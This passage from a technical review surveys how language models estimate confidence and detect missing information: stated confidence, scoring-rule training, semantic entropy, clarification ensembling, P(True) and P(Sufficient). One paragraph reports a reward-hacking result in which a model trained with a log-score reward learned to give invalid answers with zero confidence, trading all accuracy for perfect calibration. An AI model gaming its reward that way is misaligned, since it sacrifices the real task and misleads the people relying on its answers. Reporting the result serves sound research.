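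When a prompt asked for a confidence rating and a solution together, the similarity between the two directions fell as low as −0.63, so they were partly opposed. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem inflates confidence. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. Something about the joint request seems to matter, but the effort of solving the problem can't be the cause.

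To fix this, they estimate the model's accuracy from its activations and then shift the activations until the stated confidence matches the estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Most of the improvement comes from the accuracy estimate, which a system with access to activations could report directly.

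### Training a model to state better numbers

Another approach is to reward the model for accurate numbers. This calls for a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual reward. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

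$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

For an answer with a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as before, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also maximizes it by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model guesses "Bogor" with a 25% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.06 at a confidence of 0.25 and −0.43 at a confidence of 0.95.

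Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. The logarithmic score gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest guess with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues trained a model this way on a toy prediction task, and it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. On ordinary questions, the same reward did not cause this behavior and did only slightly worse than the Brier version.

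Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the logarithmic score but avoid the problem by generating the answer first and rewarding only the number that follows. The table compares their model with the untrained one, and Damani and colleagues' model with one trained on correctness alone:

| Study and test questions | ECE, without / with | AUROC, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.37 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.69 |
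| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, MedQA | 0.45 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.66 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.64 |

The main models are Qwen2.5 7B, trained on HotpotQA, and Llama 3 8B, trained on TriviaQA. Accuracy on those two datasets hardly changed. On unfamiliar questions, the models' stated confidence ranks answers better than before training but is often still far from calibrated. Damani and colleagues also found that their model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 1.

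Damani and colleagues found that instructing a model to analyse its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than training did. When they gave the model trained only for correctness the same instructions as the one also trained for calibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model also trained for calibration reached 0.09, even without the written analysis.

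*ConfTuner* (2025) is a similar method. Miao and Ungar describe it as fine-tuning with proper scoring rules and contrast it with methods based on reinforcement learning.

Little of this work deals with evidence that changes. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on questions without any supporting documents. Damani and colleagues came closer by removing none, one or both of the two key paragraphs needed for a HotpotQA question, always leaving eight paragraphs in total. One test question, about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, had no useful paragraphs left. The trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4 and added a note that the text didn't state his nationality. The untrained model answered "Italian" with a confidence of 0.8.

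AUROC was 0.80 on this mixture of complete and incomplete evidence, compared with 0.69 when both key paragraphs were always present. A higher AUROC would be expected if the model's stated confidence drops when a paragraph is missing. But the results pool all three conditions and don't compare the same question with and without a paragraph, so they can't show how closely confidence follows the evidence.

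Li and colleagues note that earlier training methods, including these two, don't explicitly train confidence to track success as evidence changes. The closest exception they discuss is LA-CDM, a system for medical diagnosis. The model proposes a diagnosis and states its confidence in it as a number, which the system uses to decide whether to order another test.

Without special training, stated confidence follows the evidence only loosely. Across Li and colleagues' three datasets, its change correlation was between 0.22 and 0.41 for Kimi K2.6 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. It can also change for the wrong reason. Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy was rising.

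### Asking what is missing

A model can also put its judgement in words, by naming what it lacks. Someone can check a claim such as "the year is missing" against the text, which is impossible with a bare "60%". Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, build a test for sufficiency on this idea:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the question and the context and states what is missing. It does this five times at a temperature of 0.5.
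2. A program turns the five statements into vectors and picks the one most similar to the others on average. If the statements have too little in common, the system can default to "insufficient".
3. GPT-4o checks whether the supposedly missing information is in the context after all. If it is, the verdict is "sufficient", and otherwise "insufficient".

The repetition is there because single judgements are unstable. One context reports that the band Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour, and the question is how much they earned from the tour. One run called the context sufficient. Another called it insufficient, because the text doesn't separate tour income from the rest. (The second run arguably has the better case, but the benchmark's label is "sufficient".)

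The check in the third step corrected up to 37% of the errors left after the second, depending on the dataset. But it can miss other gaps in the information because it tests only the model's claim about what is missing. If the model said after four clues that the city's climate was missing, GPT-4o would find "tropical" among the clues and label them sufficient, even though four cities still fit.

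Jain and Garimella compared their method with two others. One is Joren and colleagues' prompt for judging sufficiency, here given to GPT-4o. The other, MIGRES, tells a model to answer or to write "unanswerable" and summarise what is missing. To limit the effect of memorised facts, they first removed questions that GPT-4o could answer with no context, which eliminated more than half of HotpotQA. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct verdicts:

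| Dataset | Better of the two baselines | Jain and Garimella's method |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue-Full | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| BBC | 66.9 | 78.8 |
| Reddit | 59.5 | 69.7 |
| Yelp | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 57.6 |

The method did best on nine of eleven datasets. The gains were largest on the BBC, Reddit and Yelp sets, which have many open-ended questions, but these sets are small, and the advantage on Yelp is about eleven questions. Some of the improvement may come simply from making six model calls.

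The method did badly on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval because GPT-4o accepted reasonable inferences as evidence, while these benchmarks require the answer to be stated outright. When Jain and Garimella told it to accept only explicit matches, accuracy rose to 84.1% and 90.2%, ahead of both baselines. They reasonably present strictness as a setting that users can adjust to their needs, but this means someone has to define "enough" before the method can work well.

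Some of the errors they attribute to leniency are also plain mistakes. In one, the question is who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia, and the context lists only the companies that run trains there. The system treated the operators as the owners, but according to the sentence missing from the context, the government owns the lines.

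## Confidence from agreement among sampled answers

A system can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Many models state a confidence near 100 when asked for a number, and this method avoids that problem by not asking for one.

The model produces $m$ answers independently, at a temperature above zero so that they can differ. The sampled confidence in an answer $a$, which many papers call *self-consistency*, is the share of samples that match it:

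$$c(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\bigl[a^{(j)} = a\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers the city question 20 times after four clues, giving Bogor 12 times, Chiang Mai 5 times and Vientiane 3 times. Its sampled confidence in Bogor is 12/20, or 0.6.

An agreement score from twenty samples is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.11. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, so results from studies that used different temperatures aren't directly comparable.

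### Grouping answers by meaning

A program that compares strings treats "Bogor" and "It's Bogor, in Indonesia" as different answers. If 12 samples used the first wording and 8 the second, it would report a confidence of 0.6 even though the model had given the same answer every time.

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. In the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a language model checks whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If they do, they go in the same cluster. When $p_k$ is the share of answers in cluster $k$, the semantic entropy is

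$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities and gives similar results. For the twenty answers above, the shares are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and the entropy is 0.94. It would be 0 if all twenty answers meant the same thing and about 3.0 if they all differed.

Sampled confidence is the share of samples that give a particular answer, whereas entropy also depends on how the other answers are distributed. If the eight answers other than Bogor had named eight different cities, the confidence in Bogor would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise to 1.50.

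Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 model-dataset pairs, with ten samples per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct. The models date from 2023, and they answered trivia, science and arithmetic questions without supporting documents. The result is good evidence that semantic entropy detects when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, but it doesn't show that the method detects when a question leaves out necessary information.

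### What agreement leaves out

The same twenty answers give an estimate of sufficiency, which Li and colleagues define as the chance that a sampled answer is correct. The estimate is the success rate, the share of the twenty that match the true answer. Sampled confidence is the share that match the chosen answer, so it equals the success rate when the chosen answer is right. When the chosen answer is wrong, the success rate is at most one minus the confidence.

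Agreement among sampled answers measures how concentrated a model's guesses are. A model that always answers "Bogor" after four clues has a sampled confidence of 1, whichever city is the secret. The clues may exclude every other city, or Bogor may be the first tropical inland city the model produces. If other cities also fit, more samples wouldn't help, because the model never outputs them. In Zhang and colleagues' city game, Llama 3.1 70B's sampled confidence hardly rose as clues were added, with a Kendall's tau of 0.03.

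*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues more generally that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not correct. That fairly describes what the methods compute, but an AUROC of 0.79 means that consistency is still a useful clue to correctness, at least when each question has one right answer.

Ambiguous questions can have more than one correct answer, and semantic entropy barely distinguishes them from unambiguous ones. This has been tested on *AmbigQA*, a dataset of real search queries that people have labelled as ambiguous or not. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.55 with GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is chance. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop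 and Vlachos, 2026) reports 0.54 with Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the five other uncertainty measures it tests exceeded 0.55. A classifier trained on the same model's hidden states reached 0.73, so the model has some information about ambiguity that the spread of its answers doesn't reveal.

Ambiguity also makes agreement worse at predicting errors. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains theoretically why uncertainty estimates work when a question has one answer and degrade when it has several. Roughly, any spread among the sampled answers must come from the model when only one answer is right, but when several are right, some of the spread may come from the question, and the entropy doesn't separate the two sources.

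Staliūnaitė and colleagues illustrate this with the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The dataset accepts both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. When the researchers added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, that figure dropped to almost zero. The lower figure is better if either answer counts as correct. But a user who wants one of the two numbers could easily get the other, so the higher figure was more useful for deciding whether to ask the user which one they meant.

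Sampled answers can also differ when the model has enough information. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The clustering treated these as different answers, so the entropy was high even though the model could give the correct date.

Hard reasoning raises semantic entropy more than ambiguity does. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5's semantic entropy averaged 0.47 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 1.46 on the school mathematics problems it got wrong, though nearly all of those problems contain all the information needed to answer them.

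### Sampling interpretations as well as answers

Hou and colleagues' remedy, *input clarification ensembling*, is to vary the question as well as the answer. One model writes several clarifications of the question, each settling what was left open. The model under test then answers every clarified version ten times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. If $X$ is the question, $C$ the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the total entropy splits into two parts:

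$$H(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; C \mid X)}_{\text{between clarifications}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid X, C)\bigr]}_{\text{within a clarification}}$$

The first part, the *mutual information*, measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received. It is high when the question leaves out a detail that changes the answer. The second part is the average entropy that remains after the question is clarified.

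A question from Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, shows how this works. Someone asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. It was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film. Suppose two models each answer ten times per film:

| Model | Told it is the 1967 film | Told it is the 2016 film | Total entropy | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
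| Knows both films | Holloway 10 times | Johansson 10 times | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Confuses the actors | 5 times each | 5 times each | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy can't tell the two models apart because the twenty pooled answers are the same for both, even though asking the user which film they mean would fix only the first model's problem.

Hou and colleagues used the first part of the entropy to detect ambiguity in 200 AmbigQA questions and in AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. These are the AUROC values:

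| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that the main difficulty is generating the right clarifications. On AmbigQA, GPT-4 generated them using sixteen similar questions from the dataset as examples, so the 0.72 probably overstates the method's performance a little. In the city game, the method would fail just as plain sampling does if the clarifying model never generated a fact that pointed to Chiang Mai.

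The method can also find ambiguity where there is none. With GPT-4's clarifications, the first part averaged 0.28 on unambiguous questions, compared with 0.67 on ambiguous ones. Hou and colleagues also clarified the questions and measured their ambiguity again. It fell substantially on average, as it should, but they didn't test whether it fell by the right amount for each question.

### Simulating the user's reply

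Some ambiguities aren't worth clarifying. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but it almost never does. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) try to predict whether clarification would improve the answer. It helps only when there is real doubt about what the user means and the model can answer once that doubt is resolved.

The INTENT-SIM method has the model write one clarifying question and then generate ten replies to it as the user. A smaller model groups the replies by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the score. For instance, a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, and the model generates a question about whether they mean awards won or nominations. If 80% of the simulated replies are "won" and 20% are "nominated", the entropy is 0.50. If every reply were "won", it would be 0, and the system could answer without asking for clarification.

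To score the method, Zhang and Choi let a system ask about a fixed percentage of inputs and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Choosing 10% of inputs at random would achieve 10% of the improvement. With GPT-3 on AmbigQA, INTENT-SIM achieved 17% by asking about 10% of questions, and 49% by asking about 30%. But using the entropy of ordinary sampled answers gave the same results, and the AUROC values were almost the same, at 0.628 and 0.625.

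INTENT-SIM had the best AUROC in four of six combinations of task and model, but its values ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. In their 2023 preprint, Zhang and Choi partly blame the small number of samples, because ten replies repeatedly produce the same few distributions and leave many inputs tied.

Another problem with INTENT-SIM is that it measures how much the replies vary, not whether the answer depends on them. If the model asked whether the user saw *The Jungle Book* at the cinema or at home, the replies might split evenly, even though the same actor voiced the snake either way. Hou and colleagues' mutual information would be zero in this case, but it treats a far-fetched clarification from the clarifying model like any other, so a question with one obvious meaning can still look ambiguous.

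### Which interpretations the model can answer

Tang and colleagues combine sampling with a check on what the model knows. Their method, CircleClar, works as follows:

1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question. It does this several times, and another prompt merges the duplicates.
2. For each answer on the list, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it.
3. The model answers each clarified question several times. An answer stays on the list if it is the most common response and its share reaches a threshold.

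The last step is to estimate confidence from sampled answers as usual, after the ambiguity has been resolved. If no answers remain, the system declines to answer. If one remains, it gives that answer, and if several remain, it asks the user.

On 1,000 AmbigQA questions and a hand-checked set of 100, CircleClar was the best method overall at detecting when a model could give two or more valid answers. The other methods tested included those of Hou and colleagues and of Zhang and Choi, and most performed close to chance. The comparison somewhat favours CircleClar, because its last step is much like the test Tang and colleagues used to decide which answers a model could give. They checked whether the model reliably produced those answers from the dataset's own clarified questions.

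The rule for deciding whether to answer or ask is also questionable. If a model knows only the 2016 film, only one answer remains, so under the rule it says "Scarlett Johansson", even to a user who means the 1967 film. If it asked which film the user meant, it could at least say that it doesn't know. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong answer also passes the check if the model gives it consistently.

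Their simplest baselines may be the most useful result for system builders. They compared sampling fifty independent answers with asking once for a list of every plausible answer, and scored both with F1, which rewards finding the valid answers and penalises including others. On the hand-checked questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68% with the list and 62% with the samples. Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model, did better with the samples, scoring 33% against 23% with the list. A strong model can apparently list alternatives it would rarely give as its answer, so asking it once for a list can work better than repeating the question many times.

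### The cost in model calls

A logit-based or hidden-state probe needs about one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the model's layers, once the model has an answer. Sampling methods have to generate whole answers, and each token of an answer takes its own forward pass. The table gives typical costs for one question, assuming five clarifications for Hou and colleagues' method:

| Method | Extra work for one question |
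|---|---|
| Logit-based or hidden-state probe | About 1 forward pass |
| Sampled confidence | 20 answers |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers and up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another |
| INTENT-SIM | 1 clarifying question, 10 short replies and the checks between them |
| Input clarification ensembling | 5 clarifications, 50 answers and the grouping |

The checks take little compute if a small model does them, and Zhang and Choi found that sampling accounted for most of the total. Running the samples in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the compute. Short answers such as city names take little compute to generate, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before each one. In a conversation, the system also has to repeat the procedure whenever the user adds something, so twenty samples at each of ten turns means two hundred answers. Halving the standard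 error takes four times as many samples.

Sampling several answers to check whether they agree is hard to justify at every turn of an ordinary chat. It makes more sense before a rare and costly action, such as buying a non-refundable ticket, or when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. It also suits reasoning models, whose final-token probabilities carry little information.

Researchers can also limit the sampling to training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, sampled several clarifying questions at each step and rewarded those whose answers raised the probability the model gave to the user's true goal. The trained model decides whether to ask, and writes the question, without sampling alternatives. Across five agents, it raised the success rate on simulated customer-service tasks by 3.7% on average and added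 0.3 steps per task.

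## Asking the model whether the information is sufficient, and reading the probability

Having the model answer once and then judge that answer takes less compute than sampling many answers. The prompt shows the model its answer with a question that allows only two replies, A or B, and the score is the probability the model gives to "A" as its next token. This probability is graded, whereas the letter the model writes would give only a yes or a no.

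The meaning of the score depends on the question. For P(True), A means that the answer is correct. For P(Sufficient), A means that the information so far leaves that answer as the only possible one. In the city game of Zhang and colleagues, switching from P(True) to P(Sufficient) reduced one model's calibration error on the same answers from 80% to 5%.

### P(True): is the answer correct?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and tested it mostly on base models. The procedure has three steps:

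1. The model answers the question, say with "Bogor".
2. A second prompt repeats the question, gives Bogor as the proposed answer, and offers the options (A) True and (B) False.
3. The researcher reads the logits of the two letters at the point where the model would write its reply, and converts them to a probability.

If only the two letters count, the softmax function reduces to

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}$$

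Suppose the logits are 1.2 for A and 2.6 for B. The probability of A is then 20%. At temperature zero the model would write "B", but it would also write "B" if the probability of A were 2% or 49%, so the letter shows only that A is less likely than B.

Lettered options also matter because they give each answer only one wording. Kadavath and colleagues found that the largest model they tested, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests with lettered options. They would not expect this if the options were not shown, because the model would then have to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer.

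The 52-billion-parameter model was worse at judging its own answers than answers people had written. On the human-written answers, half of which were right, its P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. On its own answers, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. A model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible, which makes them hard to catch. Models of every size could more easily sort answers from smaller models into right and wrong.

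Kadavath and colleagues found two remedies. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, and did less to help rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them helped considerably on short answers, and less on long ones such as computer code. This second method also brings back some of the computation that sampling requires. With these changes, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general, and the gap grew with model size.

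Chat training disrupts the model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained on human feedback, and the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a question with two options, that temperature would turn a probability of 98% into 83%.

But temperature only shrinks the difference between the two logits. It doesn't change which is larger, so a score above 50% stays above 50%. If a model gives 95% to "True" when a third of its answers are right, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the score only to 76%. Correcting that takes a shift as well as a rescaling, and someone has to fit the shift on questions with known answers.

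### P(Sufficient): do the clues leave only this answer?

Zhang and colleagues use the same procedure but ask the model whether the information provided is enough, alone, to entail that the correct answer is exactly Bogor. Option A means yes. Option B means the information is insufficient, allows other answers, or contradicts Bogor.

Here is what a perfect judge would report in the city game, assuming that the four cities that fit the first four clues are equally likely:

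| Clues and answer | P(True) | P(Sufficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Four clues, "Bogor" | 25% | 0% |
| Garden clue added, "Bogor" | 100% | 100% |
| Garden clue added, "Bandung" | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the reason for the new question. P(Sufficient) can be low even when the guess happens to be right.

In the last row, the clues are now enough, but the score is still zero because they don't entail *Bandung*. A low P(Sufficient) can therefore mean either that there are too few clues or that the model gave a wrong answer despite having enough. Asking the user for another clue helps only in the first case. Li and colleagues avoid tying the score to one guess by asking a similar question before the model has answered.

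The wording also raises the familiar problem of whether the model may use background knowledge. None of the clues mentions Bogor, so a model that took "only the information provided" literally would choose B even after the garden clue. To choose A, it has to use its own knowledge that the garden is in Bogor.

Zhang and colleagues score P(Sufficient) against whether the answer is correct, as they do every other signal, so even a perfect P(Sufficient) would look slightly miscalibrated. After four clues it would be 0%, but the guess "Bogor" is right a quarter of the time. This gap equals the rate of lucky guesses, which can't be large in games where the models are seldom right.

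The format may also introduce bias. Both of their prompts make A the affirmative option, so a model with a preference for "A" would score too high on both. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models chose "none of the above" too rarely, even after five or twenty examples. Option B in P(Sufficient) is similar to "none of the above" because it rejects the only answer offered without naming another. Swapping the letters and averaging the two scores would deal with the first bias but not the second.

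### The dialogues and the five methods

To compare the signals, Zhang and colleagues needed conversations in which every turn adds useful information. If two models played freely, the questioner might waste early turns on irrelevant or misleading questions. So the researchers had one model, the Hinter, give a helpful but non-trivial clue at each turn, and they discarded the dialogues in which the guesser never declared a correct answer to be the only possible one.

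The result was two datasets for underspecified questions. The first is a version of Twenty Questions, where the clues are yes/no answers about a secret such as "television". It has 226 secrets and 1,848 turns. The second, the city game, allows open questions and has 223 cities and 1,625 turns. The models under test read these finished transcripts and guess at each turn, but never choose the questions.

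Two existing quiz datasets, GRACE and TrickMe, contain questions that are clear but difficult. Each question gives a series of clues to one answer, with the obscure clues first. A GRACE question whose answer is the surname Coltrane opens with someone's arrangement of excerpts from Stravinsky's *The Firebird* and ends with the saxophonist who recorded the album *Giant Steps*. People wrote the TrickMe questions to make models give confident wrong answers, while keeping the questions solvable for humans.

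The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, all released in 2024. At each turn the model gave one answer, and five methods rated that same answer:

- a stated number from 0 to 100
- a stated number after written reasoning
- sampled confidence
- P(True)
- P(Sufficient)

### How well the scores match accuracy

The table gives InfoECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage of the dialogue, for the city game. Lower is better. The last row is a baseline, separate from the five methods. It shows roughly what a program would score if it reported 0% confidence at every turn, which would make the gap equal to the model's accuracy.

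| Signal | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 74.9% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Stated after reasoning | 70.3% | 70.2% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Sampled confidence | 38.1% | 56.9% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| P(True) | 67.1% | 80.0% | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| P(Sufficient) | 35.2% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Always 0% | 14.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 16.1% |

P(Sufficient) is the best of the five methods for every model, by a wide margin for Llama 70B. But for the other three models, the program that always reports 0% beats all five methods.

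This happens because the models were rarely right. An average dialogue in the city game has about seven turns, and each model got about one of them right. Almost any score that stays low will look well calibrated on such data, whether or not it responds to the clues, so low InfoECE values need a closer look. The high values of the other methods do show overconfidence, since a score of 80% or 90% is far too high when accuracy is below 20%.

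Llama 70B's result is more convincing than the others. In Twenty Questions, the model was right on 34% of turns, and its P(Sufficient) score averaged 34.8%. The InfoECE of P(Sufficient) was 13.1%, compared with 33.0% for sampling and about 34% for a constant score of zero.

That success doesn't extend to every model. These are the full results for Llama 8B on three of the datasets, with InfoECE first and then Kendall's tau, which is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it has no trend:

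| Signal | Twenty Questions | City game | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 67.8% / −0.06 | 74.9% / −0.07 | 51.0% / 0.52 |
| Stated after reasoning | 63.8% / 0.47 | 70.3% / 0.38 | 45.2% / 0.43 |
| Sampled confidence | 18.1% / 0.37 | 38.1% / 0.09 | 10.6% / 0.52 |
| P(True) | 69.0% / 0.42 | 67.1% / 0.20 | 50.4% / 0.48 |
| P(Sufficient) | 41.1% / 0.39 | 35.2% / 0.69 | 23.8% / 0.54 |

Sampled confidence is much better calibrated than P(Sufficient) on Twenty Questions and GRACE. It is also better calibrated on TrickMe (19.0% versus 33.7%) and nearly as well calibrated in the city game. Someone with only this model would have little reason to prefer P(Sufficient) for calibration, though it takes far less computation.

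The advantage of sampling on the quiz questions makes sense, because the first clue to "Coltrane" already determines the answer. Read literally, the P(Sufficient) question should therefore get a "yes" from the start when it is asked about the right answer, however unlikely the model was to find that answer. Agreement among samples is closer to measuring whether the model can work out the answer, which is what matters there. For the two Qwen models, however, sampling had no clear advantage. On GRACE and TrickMe, the InfoECE values for sampling, P(True) and P(Sufficient) were all between 28% and 40%.

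Asking whether the information was sufficient also didn't help with Qwen 72B on Twenty Questions. P(Sufficient) had an InfoECE of 45.9%, compared with 42.1% for P(True) and 45.7% for sampling. The model was right on 32% of turns.

Zhang and colleagues left out methods that rescale confidence after the fact, which they regard as a separate line of research. This is a reasonable limit for a study, but it makes InfoECE a harsh test. A developer with some graded examples can correct a signal that is too high by a constant amount, though that correction can't make the signal respond to clues that don't affect it.

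### Whether the scores rise with the clues

Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, so a method gets no credit for giving low ones. This makes it a fairer comparison of all five methods, and P(Sufficient) still does well on it. In the city game, P(Sufficient) had the highest tau for both models, 0.69 for Llama 8B and 0.84 for Qwen 72B, while sampled confidence had only 0.09 and 0.13.

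Stated confidence did better here than its calibration would suggest. For Qwen 72B, the number stated after reasoning had a tau of 0.79 in the city game and 0.72 in Twenty Questions, where it beat P(Sufficient). The model's stated numbers rose as clues arrived but started far too high. For Llama 8B, the plain stated number had no upward trend in either guessing game.

Zhang and colleagues also asked for confidence in the *true* answer at each turn, whatever the model had guessed. Every method's tau rose substantially, and the tau for P(Sufficient) reached 0.94 for Qwen 72B in the city game and 0.92 for Llama 70B in Twenty Questions. Part of the unsteadiness in the ordinary results must therefore come from the guess changing between turns. A working system doesn't know the true answer, but it could ask the P(Sufficient) question about several candidates, using one forward pass for each.

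The choice of dialogues favors any signal that rises with the turn number, because the clues always look sufficient at the last turn. The data exclude conversations where the clues never looked sufficient, which are the ones where low confidence matters most.

### Replacing a clue with an empty exchange

Zhang and colleagues' placebo test compares the effect of the next real clue with that of an empty exchange. (Not all of the placebos are quite empty. "Is it part of reality?" rules out unicorns.)

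Averaged over the four models, confidence changed by this many percentage points:

| Signal | Twenty Questions: placebo / real clue | City game: placebo / real clue |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | −1.9 / +2.6 | −0.1 / +2.4 |
| Stated after reasoning | −0.7 / +3.4 | −0.2 / +5.7 |
| Sampled confidence | +0.8 / +1.7 | −1.8 / +9.8 |
| P(True) | −3.9 / +0.5 | +5.6 / +14.1 |
| P(Sufficient) | −3.9 / +12.5 | −10.7 / +3.6 |

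P(Sufficient) separated real clues from placebos best in both games, by 16 points in Twenty Questions and 14 in the city game. In Twenty Questions, it was the only signal that responded much to a real clue.

Of these measures, P(True) most resembles a turn counter, at least in the city game. For Llama 8B, it rose by 11.8 points after a placebo and by only 9.7 after a real clue. For Qwen 72B, it rose by 14.6 points after a placebo, about half as much as after a real clue. Stated confidence was erratic. For example, Qwen 7B's stated confidence fell by 9.3 points after a real clue in the city game.

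In the city game, most of P(Sufficient)'s advantage comes from its fall after a placebo, which is an empty exchange. Llama 70B's score went from 14.3% to 3.0% after a placebo, and to 27.6% after a real clue. Zhang and colleagues consider this fall a strength of the method because it shows that the score doesn't simply rise with the number of turns.

The change in the score does show that, but it is also an error. An empty exchange takes no clues away, so the score should stay the same. Something other than the evidence must have moved it, perhaps the uselessness of the latest answer. In a live conversation, where many turns carry no information, a score like this could drop below a threshold and trigger a needless question.

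Qwen 72B is a counterexample in the city game. Its P(Sufficient) fell from 65.0% to 53.2% after a placebo and to 52.0% after a real clue, so the score didn't distinguish the two. A good clue can rightly lower confidence if it rules out the current guess, but that hardly explains an average fall of 13 points, about as large as the fall after a placebo.

The fall is also hard to reconcile with this model's tau of 0.84, the highest in the city game. That tau means that, in an average dialogue, confidence was lower at the later turn in at most 8% of pairs of turns. A few very large drops could produce both figures, or the placebo test may have used an unusual set of turns. Either way, the model failed the more direct test despite its high tau.

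### Giving the same clues as a summary

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the form of the conversation matters. They had a model condense the clues so far into a sentence or two, without adding or removing anything important, and gave the models this summary in a single prompt. Accuracy hardly changed. In Twenty Questions, it went from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama 8B and from 33.9% to 32.3% for Llama 70B, so the summaries must have kept most of the useful information.

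P(Sufficient) changed a great deal. In Twenty Questions, its average fell from 63.1% to 13.2% for Qwen 7B and from 34.8% to 15.3% for Llama 70B. The other signals moved less consistently:

| Model, game and signal | Full dialogue | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, city game, P(True) | 80.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 8B, city game, stated number | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama 70B, city game, stated number | 80.6% | 87.7% |
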